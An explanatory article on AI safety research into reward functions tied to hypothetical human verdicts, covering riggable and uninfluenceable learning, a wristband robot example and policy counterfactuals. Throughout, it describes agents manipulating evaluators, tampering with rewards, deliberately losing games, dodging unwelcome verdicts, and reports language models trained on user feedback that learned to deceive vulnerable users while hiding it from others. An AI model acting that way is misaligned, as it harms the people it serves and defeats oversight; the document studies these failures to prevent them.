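# Goals tied to a hypothetical human verdict, and whether they remove the incentive to manipulate it

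## What a goal tied to a human verdict is, and four ways an agent could affect the verdict

A goal tied to a hypothetical human verdict is an objective for an artificial agent that depends on what a person would say in circumstances that may never come about. A designer might tell a machine to do whatever its owner would have asked for if the owner had never switched it on. The idea comes from AI safety research and addresses the worry that an agent rewarded when people approve of its work can sometimes get more reward by manipulating them than by doing the work. If the reward depends instead on approval in a situation the agent's actions cannot affect, the agent seems to have nothing to gain from flattering, deceiving or pressuring anyone to get that approval. How far this holds depends on how the designer specifies the situation, what else affects the reward, and how capable the agent is.

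The evaluator is the person, group or simulated person whose judgement the goal refers to, and the verdict is what the evaluator says. A verdict can be an approval, a score, or a choice of which goal the agent should pursue. An actual verdict is one the evaluator gives in the world where the agent acts. A hypothetical verdict is the one the evaluator would give under stated conditions, which need not hold in that world.

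### Agents, policies and rewards

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent as interacting with its environment in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a keystroke or a motor movement, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that determines the agent's action after each possible history. In reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward, which is a number, and its objective is to collect as much reward as it can on average.

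"On average" has an exact meaning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, attach the reward to a complete history *h*. If *R*(*h*) is the reward for that history and *P*(*h* | π) is the probability that policy π produces it, the expected reward of the policy is

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*h* | π) · *R*(*h*),

summed over all complete histories. A policy that brings 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected reward of 5, and an agent that maximises expected reward will choose it over a certain 4. To say that an agent has a reason to do something means no more than this: doing it raises the expected reward. The word implies nothing about feelings or awareness.

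A reward creates many incentives that its designer never wrote down. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the video game Pong. An agent rewarded for scoring points has an incentive to send the ball where the opponent cannot reach it and to find out where those places are, although neither is part of the scoring rule.

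### Why designers refer to a human verdict at all

Most tasks outside games have no ready-made score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. A rough substitute may lead to behaviour that scores well but leaves the table dirty. Demonstration does not always help either, because a person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human shape how to move. However, people can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

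So Christiano and colleagues asked people to judge. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better of the two, taking three to five seconds over a typical answer. A program then fitted an estimated reward to these choices. If the estimate gives the first clip a total of *R*₁ and the second a total of *R*₂, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

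*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73%. The program adjusts the estimate until these probabilities match the recorded choices as well as possible, while the agent learns to maximise the estimate. The agent learned Atari games and simulated movement from judgements on less than 1% of its interactions, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

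The approach assumes, as Leike and colleagues state, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They note that checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, but that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. Other designs rely even more on judgement. An approval-directed agent, for example, takes the action it expects an evaluator would rate highest after considering it at length.

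The agent's reward therefore depends on the evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the agent acts on its goal while still learning what that goal is, the person's feedback becomes a target for it to optimise.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues separate three goals with a small thought experiment. An envelope holds a sheet of paper, and the sheet describes what the agent is to earn reward for: cleaning rooms, say, or cataloguing books. The designer can tell the agent to maximise

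- the reward that the sheet described an hour ago;
- the reward that the sheet will describe an hour from now;
- the reward that the sheet would have described an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on.

The agent cannot change what the sheet said an hour ago, though it can open the envelope or look for other evidence of what was in it. If the goal depends instead on what the sheet will say in an hour, the agent can write the sheet itself. Armstrong and colleagues call such a goal riggable, since the agent's policy can change the expected verdict. When the goal refers to a world without the agent, the agent can still slip a forged note into the envelope, but this is pointless because the note carries no information about what would otherwise have been there. They call this goal and the one about the hour-old sheet uninfluenceable, because facts about the environment settle them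 whatever the agent does, provided that the agent properly obeys the instruction.

Suppose the agent has time either to clean eight rooms or to catalogue five books, for one point each, and assigns a probability of ¾ to its owner having written "rooms" in its absence and ¼ to "books". Cleaning then has an expected reward of ¾ × 8 = 6, and cataloguing ¼ × 5 = 1.25. Forging a note that awards a thousand points for idleness has an expected reward of 0, because neither sheet the owner might have written awards points for forgery or idleness. Under the goal that refers to the sheet an hour from now, the same forgery yields a thousand points.

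For a fixed task, the old sheet may well be the best choice, but it contains only what the owner had thought of by the time it was written. A hypothetical verdict can be based on what the owner would write after another hour, or another year, of thought. The agent must then estimate the contents of a sheet that nobody will write.

### What counts as manipulation

Forging a note involves no one else. The agent could also get the sheet it wants by influencing the person who writes it, and then the kind of influence matters. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Informing supplies relevant and trustworthy evidence and leaves the person to weigh it, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. This definition of manipulation is essentially the one in *Evaluating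 Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. The study counts deception as a special case of manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead emphasises the target's lack of full awareness or understanding.

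Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives counterexamples to each of the main candidates. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what is going on. One that counts any non-rational influence includes dressing well for a job interview, and one that equates manipulation with trickery excludes peer pressure. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture the concept.

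Two of the disputed points apply directly to artificial agents. The first is whether choosing which true facts to present can be manipulative. The encyclopedia's entry allows that it might be, and an agent that reports to its evaluator always makes such a choice. The second is whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate. On Michael Klenk's account, someone who influences a person while disregarding whether the method reveals real reasons to them is manipulating that person. An agent that maximises a score, with no term in its reward for the quality of the evaluator's reasons, seems to fit that description even if it has no aim to mislead.

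Much of this can stay unsettled for goals tied to a verdict. An agent rewarded according to an actual verdict has a reason to raise that verdict by whatever means works best, honest or dishonest. If the agent can't affect the verdict, it loses that reason to use either, including any reason to inform the evaluator well for the sake of a better score.

### Incentive, intention, side effect and ability

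*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of an incentive to influence something. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can affect that variable and controlling the variable is useful for getting reward. The paper's example is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so influencing the opinions is a means to reward. The program may gain by stirring up strong emotions, for instance because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. An effect that contributes nothing to reward is a side effect, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive over it, even if every optimal policy produces it.

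Deciding whether an agent intends an outcome requires a further test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural one, in which an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. Suppose Bob burned down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire would also destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he had been certain to get the money anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway. By the same test, an agent that flatters its evaluator is doing so for the score if it would stop once a high score was guaranteed without flattery.

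An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system may fail to act on an incentive: too little data or training, too little capacity, or a learning process that settles on a mediocre strategy. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, since a system with random initial settings could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is improbable. Removing the incentive therefore removes one reason for manipulation, probably the most important, but does not rule it out. The system could also still affect people's opinions as a side effect.

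Ability is part of the incentive, because an agent has no reason to pursue influence it cannot have. Carroll and colleagues note that longer horizons make more influence possible. No recommender can addict a user in a single step, but it might over many steps. An agent can also have the ability to manipulate when its reward gives it no reason to do so. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro chatted with participants about public policy, finance or health while pursuing a covert goal. In one condition the instructions told the model to use manipulative tactics; a control group read information cards instead of chatting. The model could manipulate when prompted to, and it changed what people believed and did, although this measure of success also counts honest persuasion. How often it used manipulative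 tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Because the researchers supplied the covert goal in the prompt, the results are evidence about the model's ability and tendency to manipulate, but they don't show what a given reward would give it reason to do.

### Four routes to the verdict

An agent's conduct can bear on a verdict by four routes.

- The agent can change the evaluator, or the evidence that the evaluator sees. A house seller takes this route by painting over a damp patch the day before the survey.
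- The agent can choose what it submits for judgement, and leave the evaluator and the evidence alone. A photographer does so by taking a thousand pictures and entering the one most likely to please the jury.
- The agent can interfere with the process that computes or records the verdict, as a pupil does who alters a mark in the teacher's register. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes itself one that always awards the maximum.
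- The agent's choice can go together with the verdict through logical dependence, a link that holds because one party reasons about or computes the other's decision, with no causal influence between the two. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper on rational choice, offers the comparison of two calculators working on the same sum: their displays agree, though neither affects the other.

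## Why an agent has reason to steer an actual verdict

How much an agent can gain by steering an actual verdict depends on how its reward is defined in terms of that verdict. A little algebra gives the exact relationship.

### Rewards that depend on an event

Let *X* be an event, such as "the evaluator approves the plan". In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) represent *X* by an indicator *I*_X, a function that maps each complete history *h* to the probability that *X* happened, given that history. Its value is 1 if *X* definitely happened, 0 if it definitely did not, and in between if the agent's observations leave the matter open. If *X* is a fair coin landing heads and nobody looks at the coin, *I*_X(*h*) = ½ for every *h*. The probability of *X* under a policy is the expected value of the indicator, calculated in the same way as an expected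 reward.

A conditional reward equals one function, *R*₁, if *X* happens and another, *R*₀, if it does not. This leaves open what the agent earns when the history does not settle whether *X* happened. A compound reward closes the gap by weighting the two functions:

*R*(*h*) = *I*_X(*h*) · *R*₁(*h*) + (1 − *I*_X(*h*)) · *R*₀(*h*).

Suppose that the agent can earn *v*₁ on average when *R*₁ applies and *v*₀ when *R*₀ applies, and let *p* be the probability of *X*. Its expected reward is then

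*p* · *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *v*₀ = *v*₀ + *p* · (*v*₁ − *v*₀).

If *v*₁ is 10, *v*₀ is 1 and *p* is one half, the agent expects 5.5. Making *X* certain would raise this to 10, so the agent has reason to sacrifice up to 4.5 points to do so. Such an incentive exists whenever one verdict leads to an easier goal than the other and the agent can shift the odds, even if the evaluator is not gullible.

An event is unriggable if, at every point in every history, its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on, and riggable otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke define compound rewards only for unriggable events, because with a riggable event the same formula gives the agent a motive to change the event's probability.

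### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot at a concert venue, in a country where nobody under 18 may buy alcohol. The robot first works at the entrance. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance matches their age group two times in three. The robot can give a customer an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, in which case only adults get a wristband. If the robot decides without asking, there is a 1% chance that a human checks the customer's ID afterwards, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot. The robot also loses a point for asking for ID, because this bothers the customer. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it earns a point for giving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses a point for giving one to someone without.

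Each reward works well on its own. At the entrance, if a customer looks adult, giving them a wristband is a mistake with probability ⅓, and a human catches the mistake one time in a hundred, so the robot's expected fine is 1/300. Refusing has an expected fine of 2/300, and asking loses it a full point. For a customer who looks under age, the fines for giving and refusing swap. The robot therefore goes by appearance and never asks. At the bar, its best policy is to serve everyone who has a wristband and nobody else.

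The trouble comes when the designer adds the two rewards together. If the robot still goes by appearance at the entrance, its expected fine is 1/300 and half of its customers reach the bar with a wristband. Its expected reward per customer is

−1/300 + ½ · 1 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

If it gives everyone a wristband, the only customers who cause a fine are minors whom a human happens to check. They make up ½ · 1/100 = 1/200 of the total. Each of them costs the robot a point and buys no drink, while all the others bring in a point:

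1/200 · (−1) + 199/200 · 1 = 99/100.

So the robot gives everyone a wristband. Compared with honest assessment, this adds 1/600 to its expected fines and 99/200 to its earnings at the bar. With these numbers, the fine would have to exceed 249 points before the robot did better by asking young-looking customers for ID than by giving them wristbands.

The wristband was supposed to carry information from the entrance to the bar. Once the drinks reward depends on it, the robot has a reason to produce wristbands whether or not the information is true. This is so even though nobody is deceived or pressured and the human checkers never make a mistake. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by making the drinks reward depend on a hypothetical wristband.

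### Changing the evaluator

When the agent changes a person rather than a record, it also matters how long the agent collects reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose way of scoring outcomes can change in response to the agent's actions. In their example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first such recommendation earns −100, because Bob scores it by his original preferences, and each later one earns +100. After three steps the system is 100 points ahead, so it gets more reward by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. If the reward depends instead on how Bob rates the whole episode at the end, a single step is enough.

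Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for an agent that can permanently switch from one way of scoring to another. If some policy gets a higher long-run average score after the switch than any policy can get without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. This is the gap between *v*₁ and *v*₀ again, with enough time for the agent to make up what it loses by closing the gap. Shortening the planning period is not a reliable remedy. Clickbait gets clicks at once and loses the user's trust later, so it can be optimal for a recommender that plans over a short period but not for one that plans further ahead.

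They say there is an incentive if every optimal policy changes how the person's scoring develops, compared with doing nothing. This is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it also includes side effects.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Because the users were simulated, the results are a poor guide to how often manipulation would work on real people, but they are better evidence that the reward favoured manipulating the few users who were vulnerable to it.

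### One rule, three sets of beliefs

So far the verdict has switched the agent between two known rewards. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues treat the general case, in which the agent learns its reward function from experience. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function for each complete history.

Their running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The options are banker, worth 10 points, and doctor, worth 1, because a banker's rewards are easier to get. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and that parent's answer decides the career. The four possible worlds are BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first and the father's second. The rule for deciding the career stays the same throughout, but its properties depend on how likely the child thinks each world is.

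| Child's beliefs before asking | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Expected reward (mother / father) | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB and DD, ½ each | ½ | ½ | 5.5 / 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds, ¼ each | ½ | ½ | 5.5 / 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | 10 / 1 | riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if each possible world fixes its own probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in. In symbols, with μ standing for a possible world,

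*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*R* | μ) · *P*(μ | *h*),

summed over all the worlds. When the parents are sure to agree, the rule has this form. The right career is a fact about the family, and asking either parent reveals it.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. This follows from a basic property of probability. An agent's confidence after seeing the evidence, averaged over what the evidence might be, equals its confidence now. The agent can decide whether to learn a fact, but it cannot plan to learn that the fact is one way rather than the other. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020), a plain-language introduction to the same work, illustrates this with a tossed coin that determines the agent's reward. Whether or not the agent looks at the coin, its average expectation stays at one half. If the agent turns the coin over to show heads, the expectation moves to 1, and the process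 is riggable.

With all four worlds equally likely, the child cannot change the odds either, since each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". Yet the process is still influenceable. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that each world fixes the right career. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD, and the rule makes banker certain, so banker must be right in BD. If the father says "doctor", the child is in BD or DD, and the rule makes doctor certain, so doctor must be right in BD. They cannot both be right, so in BD there is no fact about the career for the child to discover, and it depends on which parent the child asks.

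When the child knows that the world is BD, it has nothing left to learn. It picks a career by picking a parent, and it picks the mother.

### What an agent can do with an unriggable verdict

An unriggable process rules out pushing the average in a chosen direction, but that may not be enough. *Reward function learning: the learning process*, an earlier post on the same theory, gives a simple example. A household robot must find out whether to cook or wash, and it can ask an adult or an infant who answers at random. The rule again accepts whichever answer comes first. The adult and the infant are equally likely to say "cook", so the process is unriggable, but the robot asks the infant because the infant is nearer.

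Armstrong and colleagues describe a more drastic case in which the agent plays chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns a point if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns a point if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards while leaving the sides as they are. It would then earn a point as white if white does not win, and as black if white wins. The probability of ending up with the reward for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap and then plays to lose.

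The condition fails here because it fixes only how often, on average, the agent gets each reward, so the agent can still choose the circumstances in which it gets them. Similarly, an agent that depends on a human verdict could leave the approval rate for its proposals unchanged but arrange for the approvals to go to the proposals that are easiest to carry out.

### Policies that are worse for every candidate goal

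A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every candidate goal. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. If the goal is banking, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. If the goal is medicine, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is therefore one point better under either goal. But the mother's answer would make banking the goal and the father's would make medicine the goal, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

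Armstrong and colleagues say a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better from the same point on under every candidate reward function. They prove two results about this.

- If a process is unriggable, the policy that maximises expected reward never sacrifices reward with certainty.
- A process is riggable if and only if one can relabel its reward functions so that the optimal policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling means replacing the candidates with other reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages, while the rule for choosing among them stays as it was.

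The proof of the harder direction shows why. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different average reward functions. One can relabel the reward functions so that the steering action earns 1 under the average it leads to and −1 under the other, while the alternative action earns 2 and 0 under the same two averages. The alternative is one point better under both. But each action is scored under the average it leads to, so the agent gets 1 for steering and 0 for the alternative.

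The theorem shows that nothing in the structure of a riggable process prevents this waste of reward. Whether a riggable agent wastes reward depends on the particular reward values. Without the one-point penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother sacrifices nothing. A designer who does not know in advance which goals the agent may learn cannot count on those values being favourable.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error in a small grid, where each turn lost the agent 0.1 points. The agent could walk to the father, the mother, a pile of money (the banker's reward) or a stethoscope (the doctor's). Its rule gave the two careers even odds until the agent had asked a parent.

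- When the agent could be certain that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it still walked to the mother before collecting the money, and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 0.4 more under either reward function, but only a visit to the mother made banking the official goal.
- When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. By staying officially undecided it could collect the money and count half of its value, for 4.9 points. Judged by the career that both parents would have named, it earned −0.1.

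The second agent avoids a verdict because the verdict would be unwelcome. It doesn't manipulate anyone, and a monitor looking only for deceptive messages would find none.

Another failure is that an agent can have reason to steer the verdict after it has done the work. In the earlier post, a robot can move a lever that determines whether its task is cooking or washing. Its best policy is to cook two pizzas first, then go to the lever and set it to cooking, only so that the pizzas it has already cooked will count.

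### From unriggable back to uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every complete history, though this may need a larger set of possible worlds. Expected reward depends only on those probabilities and averages, so the same behaviour is optimal under both processes.

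*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) gives an intuitive version of this for the child example. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child cannot change the ghost's opinion, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the ghost favours banking with probability ½, the child will hear "banker" and "doctor" as often as when the two parents hold independent opinions.

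The equivalence can also work with the original four worlds, though some of the goals are then strange. In BB, the reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which gives 14.5 points. In BD, it is an even mixture of the two, which gives 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is equally likely to be in either world, so the average is 10, as before.

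This result is about arithmetic, and it should reassure a designer less than it might seem to. The chess agent's process is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and an agent with that equivalent would still lose on purpose. An agent that can be described as learning a fact may therefore be learning one that nobody wanted it to learn.

The original process is also more fragile than its equivalent. For the child, unriggability requires BD and DB to be exactly equally likely. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". The mother's answer is now certain and the father's is still even, so asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 5.5. Learning a true fact has made the process riggable. In the equivalent process, a ghost's diary would change the expected answer from both parents equally. An agent that gathers information about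 its evaluators will usually upset a coincidental balance, which is a practical reason to prefer uninfluenceable processes to merely unriggable ones.

Even an uninfluenceable process can have a bad goal. "Find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is "ask the infant". A long comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more serious case. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. It can't change which reward function it has, so the process meets both conditions, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. Both conditions concern the choice among reward functions and place no limit on what the chosen function rewards.

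### Christiano's objection

All of these failures depend on the verdict, the answer or the wristband defining the goal. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, has argued that a sensible designer would never set things up this way. He made the argument in an exchange that followed Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The post is about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent assumes that a human knows the right reward function and tries to infer it from what the human does. Armstrong claimed that an agent able to predict and manipulate people would force them to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

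Christiano replied that this could happen only in a badly built model. In the usual approach, a person's values exist before the agent takes its first action, and the person's words are evidence of them. The agent's actions may affect the words but not the values, so the learning is automatically unriggable. Christiano added that the problem would not return even if the agent had a wrong model, such as one that treats everything people say about their preferences as reliable. If that agent learns from a statement it caused, it must have failed to see that its actions would cause the statement, so it had no reason to take them for that purpose. He could not construct a Bayesian agent, one that updates a single set of probabilities on evidence, that would manipulate people in the way Armstrong described.

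Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the discussion, illustrated the point in dispute with a numerical example. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 points, and a 60% chance that the person dislikes it, which would make a dose worth −5. The agent also assumes that people report their likes correctly 80% of the time. Giving the dose has an expected value of 0.4 · 5 − 0.6 · 5 = −1, and the agent expects to learn just as much from the person's report without giving it, so it withholds the drug.

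Now suppose the agent predicts behaviour with a separate, more accurate model, in which anyone who has had a dose will say they like it. The agent foresees this statement and interprets it with the old model, which raises the probability of liking heroin from 40% to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. The expected value of the dose becomes about 2.3, so the agent administers it. The agent manipulates because it uses one model to predict what people will say and another, inconsistent model to interpret it. Taylor and Christiano both regarded this as a strange design that nobody had proposed.

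Armstrong denied that his argument needed inconsistent models. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational can explain any behaviour by attributing a suitable preference to them. If someone at gunpoint says they are extremely happy, such an agent concludes that people enjoy being threatened. He also argued that a purely predictive model contains no information about which behaviour reflects a person's values and which reflects error, so something else has to supply it. He had not seen a decent proposal for the Bayesian model that Christiano had in mind, and Christiano was himself sceptical that anyone would manage to build one.

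Everitt and colleagues later formalized Christiano's position as direct learning. The agent pursues the intended reward function, which it never observes, and treats what people tell it as data. Under three assumptions, including that the reward does not depend on the data, such an agent can have no reason to influence the data except to make them more informative. This is a considerable improvement on the wristband robot, but an agent seeking information might still interrogate someone by force.

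The drawback is that the designer must specify how likely a person is to make each possible statement, given their true values and whatever the agent has done to them. The agent cannot learn this from experience, because it never sees the true values to compare with the statements. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this assumption fails for statements that the agent has corrupted.

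Christiano's objection therefore shows that learning from people need not create an incentive to manipulate them. The incentive comes from letting the verdict define the goal. But the alternative requires an account of how what people say relates to what they value, and that account must hold even when people are manipulated. Designers who lack one have kept using the verdict itself, as in the training that Williams and Carroll studied. Everitt and colleagues point out that a goal tied to a hypothetical verdict does not need such an account, because the agent can learn by observation how people reach their verdicts.

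## Replacing the actual verdict with a hypothetical one

A designer can remove the incentive to rig a verdict by making the reward depend on what the verdict would have been if the agent had behaved in some prescribed way. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this method the policy counterfactual. It keeps the two rewards *R*₁ and *R*₀ and changes only the event that selects between them. If the original event *X* is "the evaluator approves the plan", the new event *Y* is "the evaluator would have approved the plan if the agent had followed the default policy". The default policy, π₀, is a fixed rule that the designer chooses, and the agent never has to follow it.

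### Computing the verdict that would have been given

The calculation starts from *s*, the state of the world before the agent's first action. This state includes everything already settled by then, such as a customer's age or how strict the evaluator is.

1. For each possible starting state, calculate the probability *c*(*s*) that *X* would happen if the agent followed the default policy: *c*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *s*, π₀) · *I*_X(*h*), summed over all complete histories.
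2. From the history *h* that actually occurred, infer how probable each starting state is. Bayes' rule gives this probability, *P*(*s* | *h*).
3. Average the results of step 1, using the probabilities from step 2 as weights: *I*_Y(*h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*) · *c*(*s*), summed over all starting states.

The reward is then *I*_Y · *R*₁ + (1 − *I*_Y) · *R*₀, the compound reward from before with *Y* in place of *X*.

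Suppose an evaluator is either lenient or strict. Under the default policy, a lenient evaluator would approve with probability 0.9 and a strict one with probability 0.2. If the agent is 70% confident that the evaluator is lenient, *I*_Y is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the agent then offers a bribe that either kind of evaluator would accept, actual approval becomes certain, but the approval is no evidence of leniency, so *I*_Y stays at 0.69.

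The agent could instead run a test that reveals which kind of evaluator it has. *I*_Y would then move to 0.9 with probability 0.7 or to 0.2 with probability 0.3, which again averages 0.69. The agent can find out what the hypothetical verdict is, but it cannot raise or lower the expected value.

The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose the agent has history *h* and follows some policy π from then on.

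- The numbers *c*(*s*) do not depend on π, because step 1 uses only the default policy.
- The probabilities *P*(*s* | *h*) do not depend on π either. The chance of a history is a product of the chances that the policy picks each action and the chances that the world returns each observation. A policy responds only to the history, so its factors are the same for every starting state and cancel in Bayes' rule.
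- Whatever the agent does next, its future confidence in a starting state, averaged over what it might observe, equals its present confidence.
- The expected final value of *I*_Y is therefore Σ *P*(*s* | *h*) · *c*(*s*), which is its present value. The policy π does not appear in it.

So *Y* is unriggable even when *X* is riggable. It is also uninfluenceable, because each starting state fixes the value of *c*(*s*) and the history only provides evidence about the starting state.

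### The wristband robot again

For the robot at the concert venue, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the default policy "always ask for ID". The robot would do badly if it followed this policy, with an expected reward of −1 per customer, because it would lose a point on every customer at the entrance and the same action at the bar hands out drinks at random. But the policy makes the hypothetical wristband informative, because every adult would get one and no minor would. *I*_Y is therefore the probability that the customer is an adult. The robot now earns a point for serving someone who would have had a wristband and loses one for serving someone who would not.

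The table gives the robot's expected reward for each choice at the entrance, assuming that it then does whatever pays best at the bar.

| Choice at the entrance | Looks adult, actual wristband counts | Looks adult, hypothetical wristband counts | Looks under age, actual wristband counts | Looks under age, hypothetical wristband counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 0.993 | 0.333 | 0.987 | −0.007 |
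| Refuse one | 0 | 0.327 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −0.333 | −0.333 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The robot gives a wristband to everybody when its goal depends on the actual wristband. If the goal depends on the hypothetical wristband instead, giving one to a young-looking customer brings only the risk of a fine, so the robot gives them only to customers who look adult.

Part of the difference between giving and refusing in the third column comes from information. If the robot gives an adult-looking customer a wristband, a human check may reveal that the customer is a minor, and the robot will then refuse to serve them. If it refuses the wristband, a check can reveal only that the customer is an adult, whom the robot would have served anyway. The chance of discovering a minor is worth 1/300 of a point, and the lower expected fine is worth another 1/300.

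The robot still serves many minors, because a third of the customers who look adult are under age and it would lose a full point by asking for ID, more than it would gain from the answer. If the penalty for asking were less than a third of a point, the robot would ask everyone. When its reward depends on the actual wristband, it would not ask even if there were no penalty, because an honest answer would sometimes lose it a sale. The policy counterfactual thus replaces a reason to produce wristbands with a reason to learn people's ages, though the strength of the second reason depends on the reward.

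### Making any learning process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues extend the method from a single event to any process by which an agent learns its reward function. Take a learning process, however riggable, and any default policy π₀. For each possible world μ, work out which histories the default policy would produce there and what the process would conclude from each of them. The average of those conclusions gives the new probabilities for the reward functions in that world:

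*P*′(*R* | μ) = Σ *P*(*h* | π₀, μ) · *P*(*R* | *h*), summed over all complete histories.

The agent then uses its actual history only to estimate which world it is in, so the process is uninfluenceable by definition.

In the example of the child choosing a career, suppose the default policy is "ask the mother". The right career is then banker in worlds BB and BD, and doctor in DB and DD. The original rule was influenceable because in BD there was no fact about the right career for the child to discover, and the default policy supplies one. The child may still ask the father, but his answer now matters only as evidence of what the mother would have said.

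The construction also fixes the problem with the chess agent that swapped its rewards and lost on purpose. If the default policy is to leave the rewards alone, then when the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and is rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap, so it has no reason to lose.

This works only if the world model represents the coin toss as settled but unknown to the agent, with one possible world for heads and another for tails. If the model has a single world in which the toss is random, the formula averages over the toss, and each reward function gets a probability of one half after every history. Since one function gives 1 exactly when the other gives 0, the agent gets half a point whatever it does, so it has no reason to play well or badly. Both versions are uninfluenceable, but only the first gives the agent a usable goal. The designer must therefore decide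 which random events have the same outcome in the actual and hypothetical worlds. Armstrong and O'Rourke make such a choice in one proof by moving a random ID check into the starting state.

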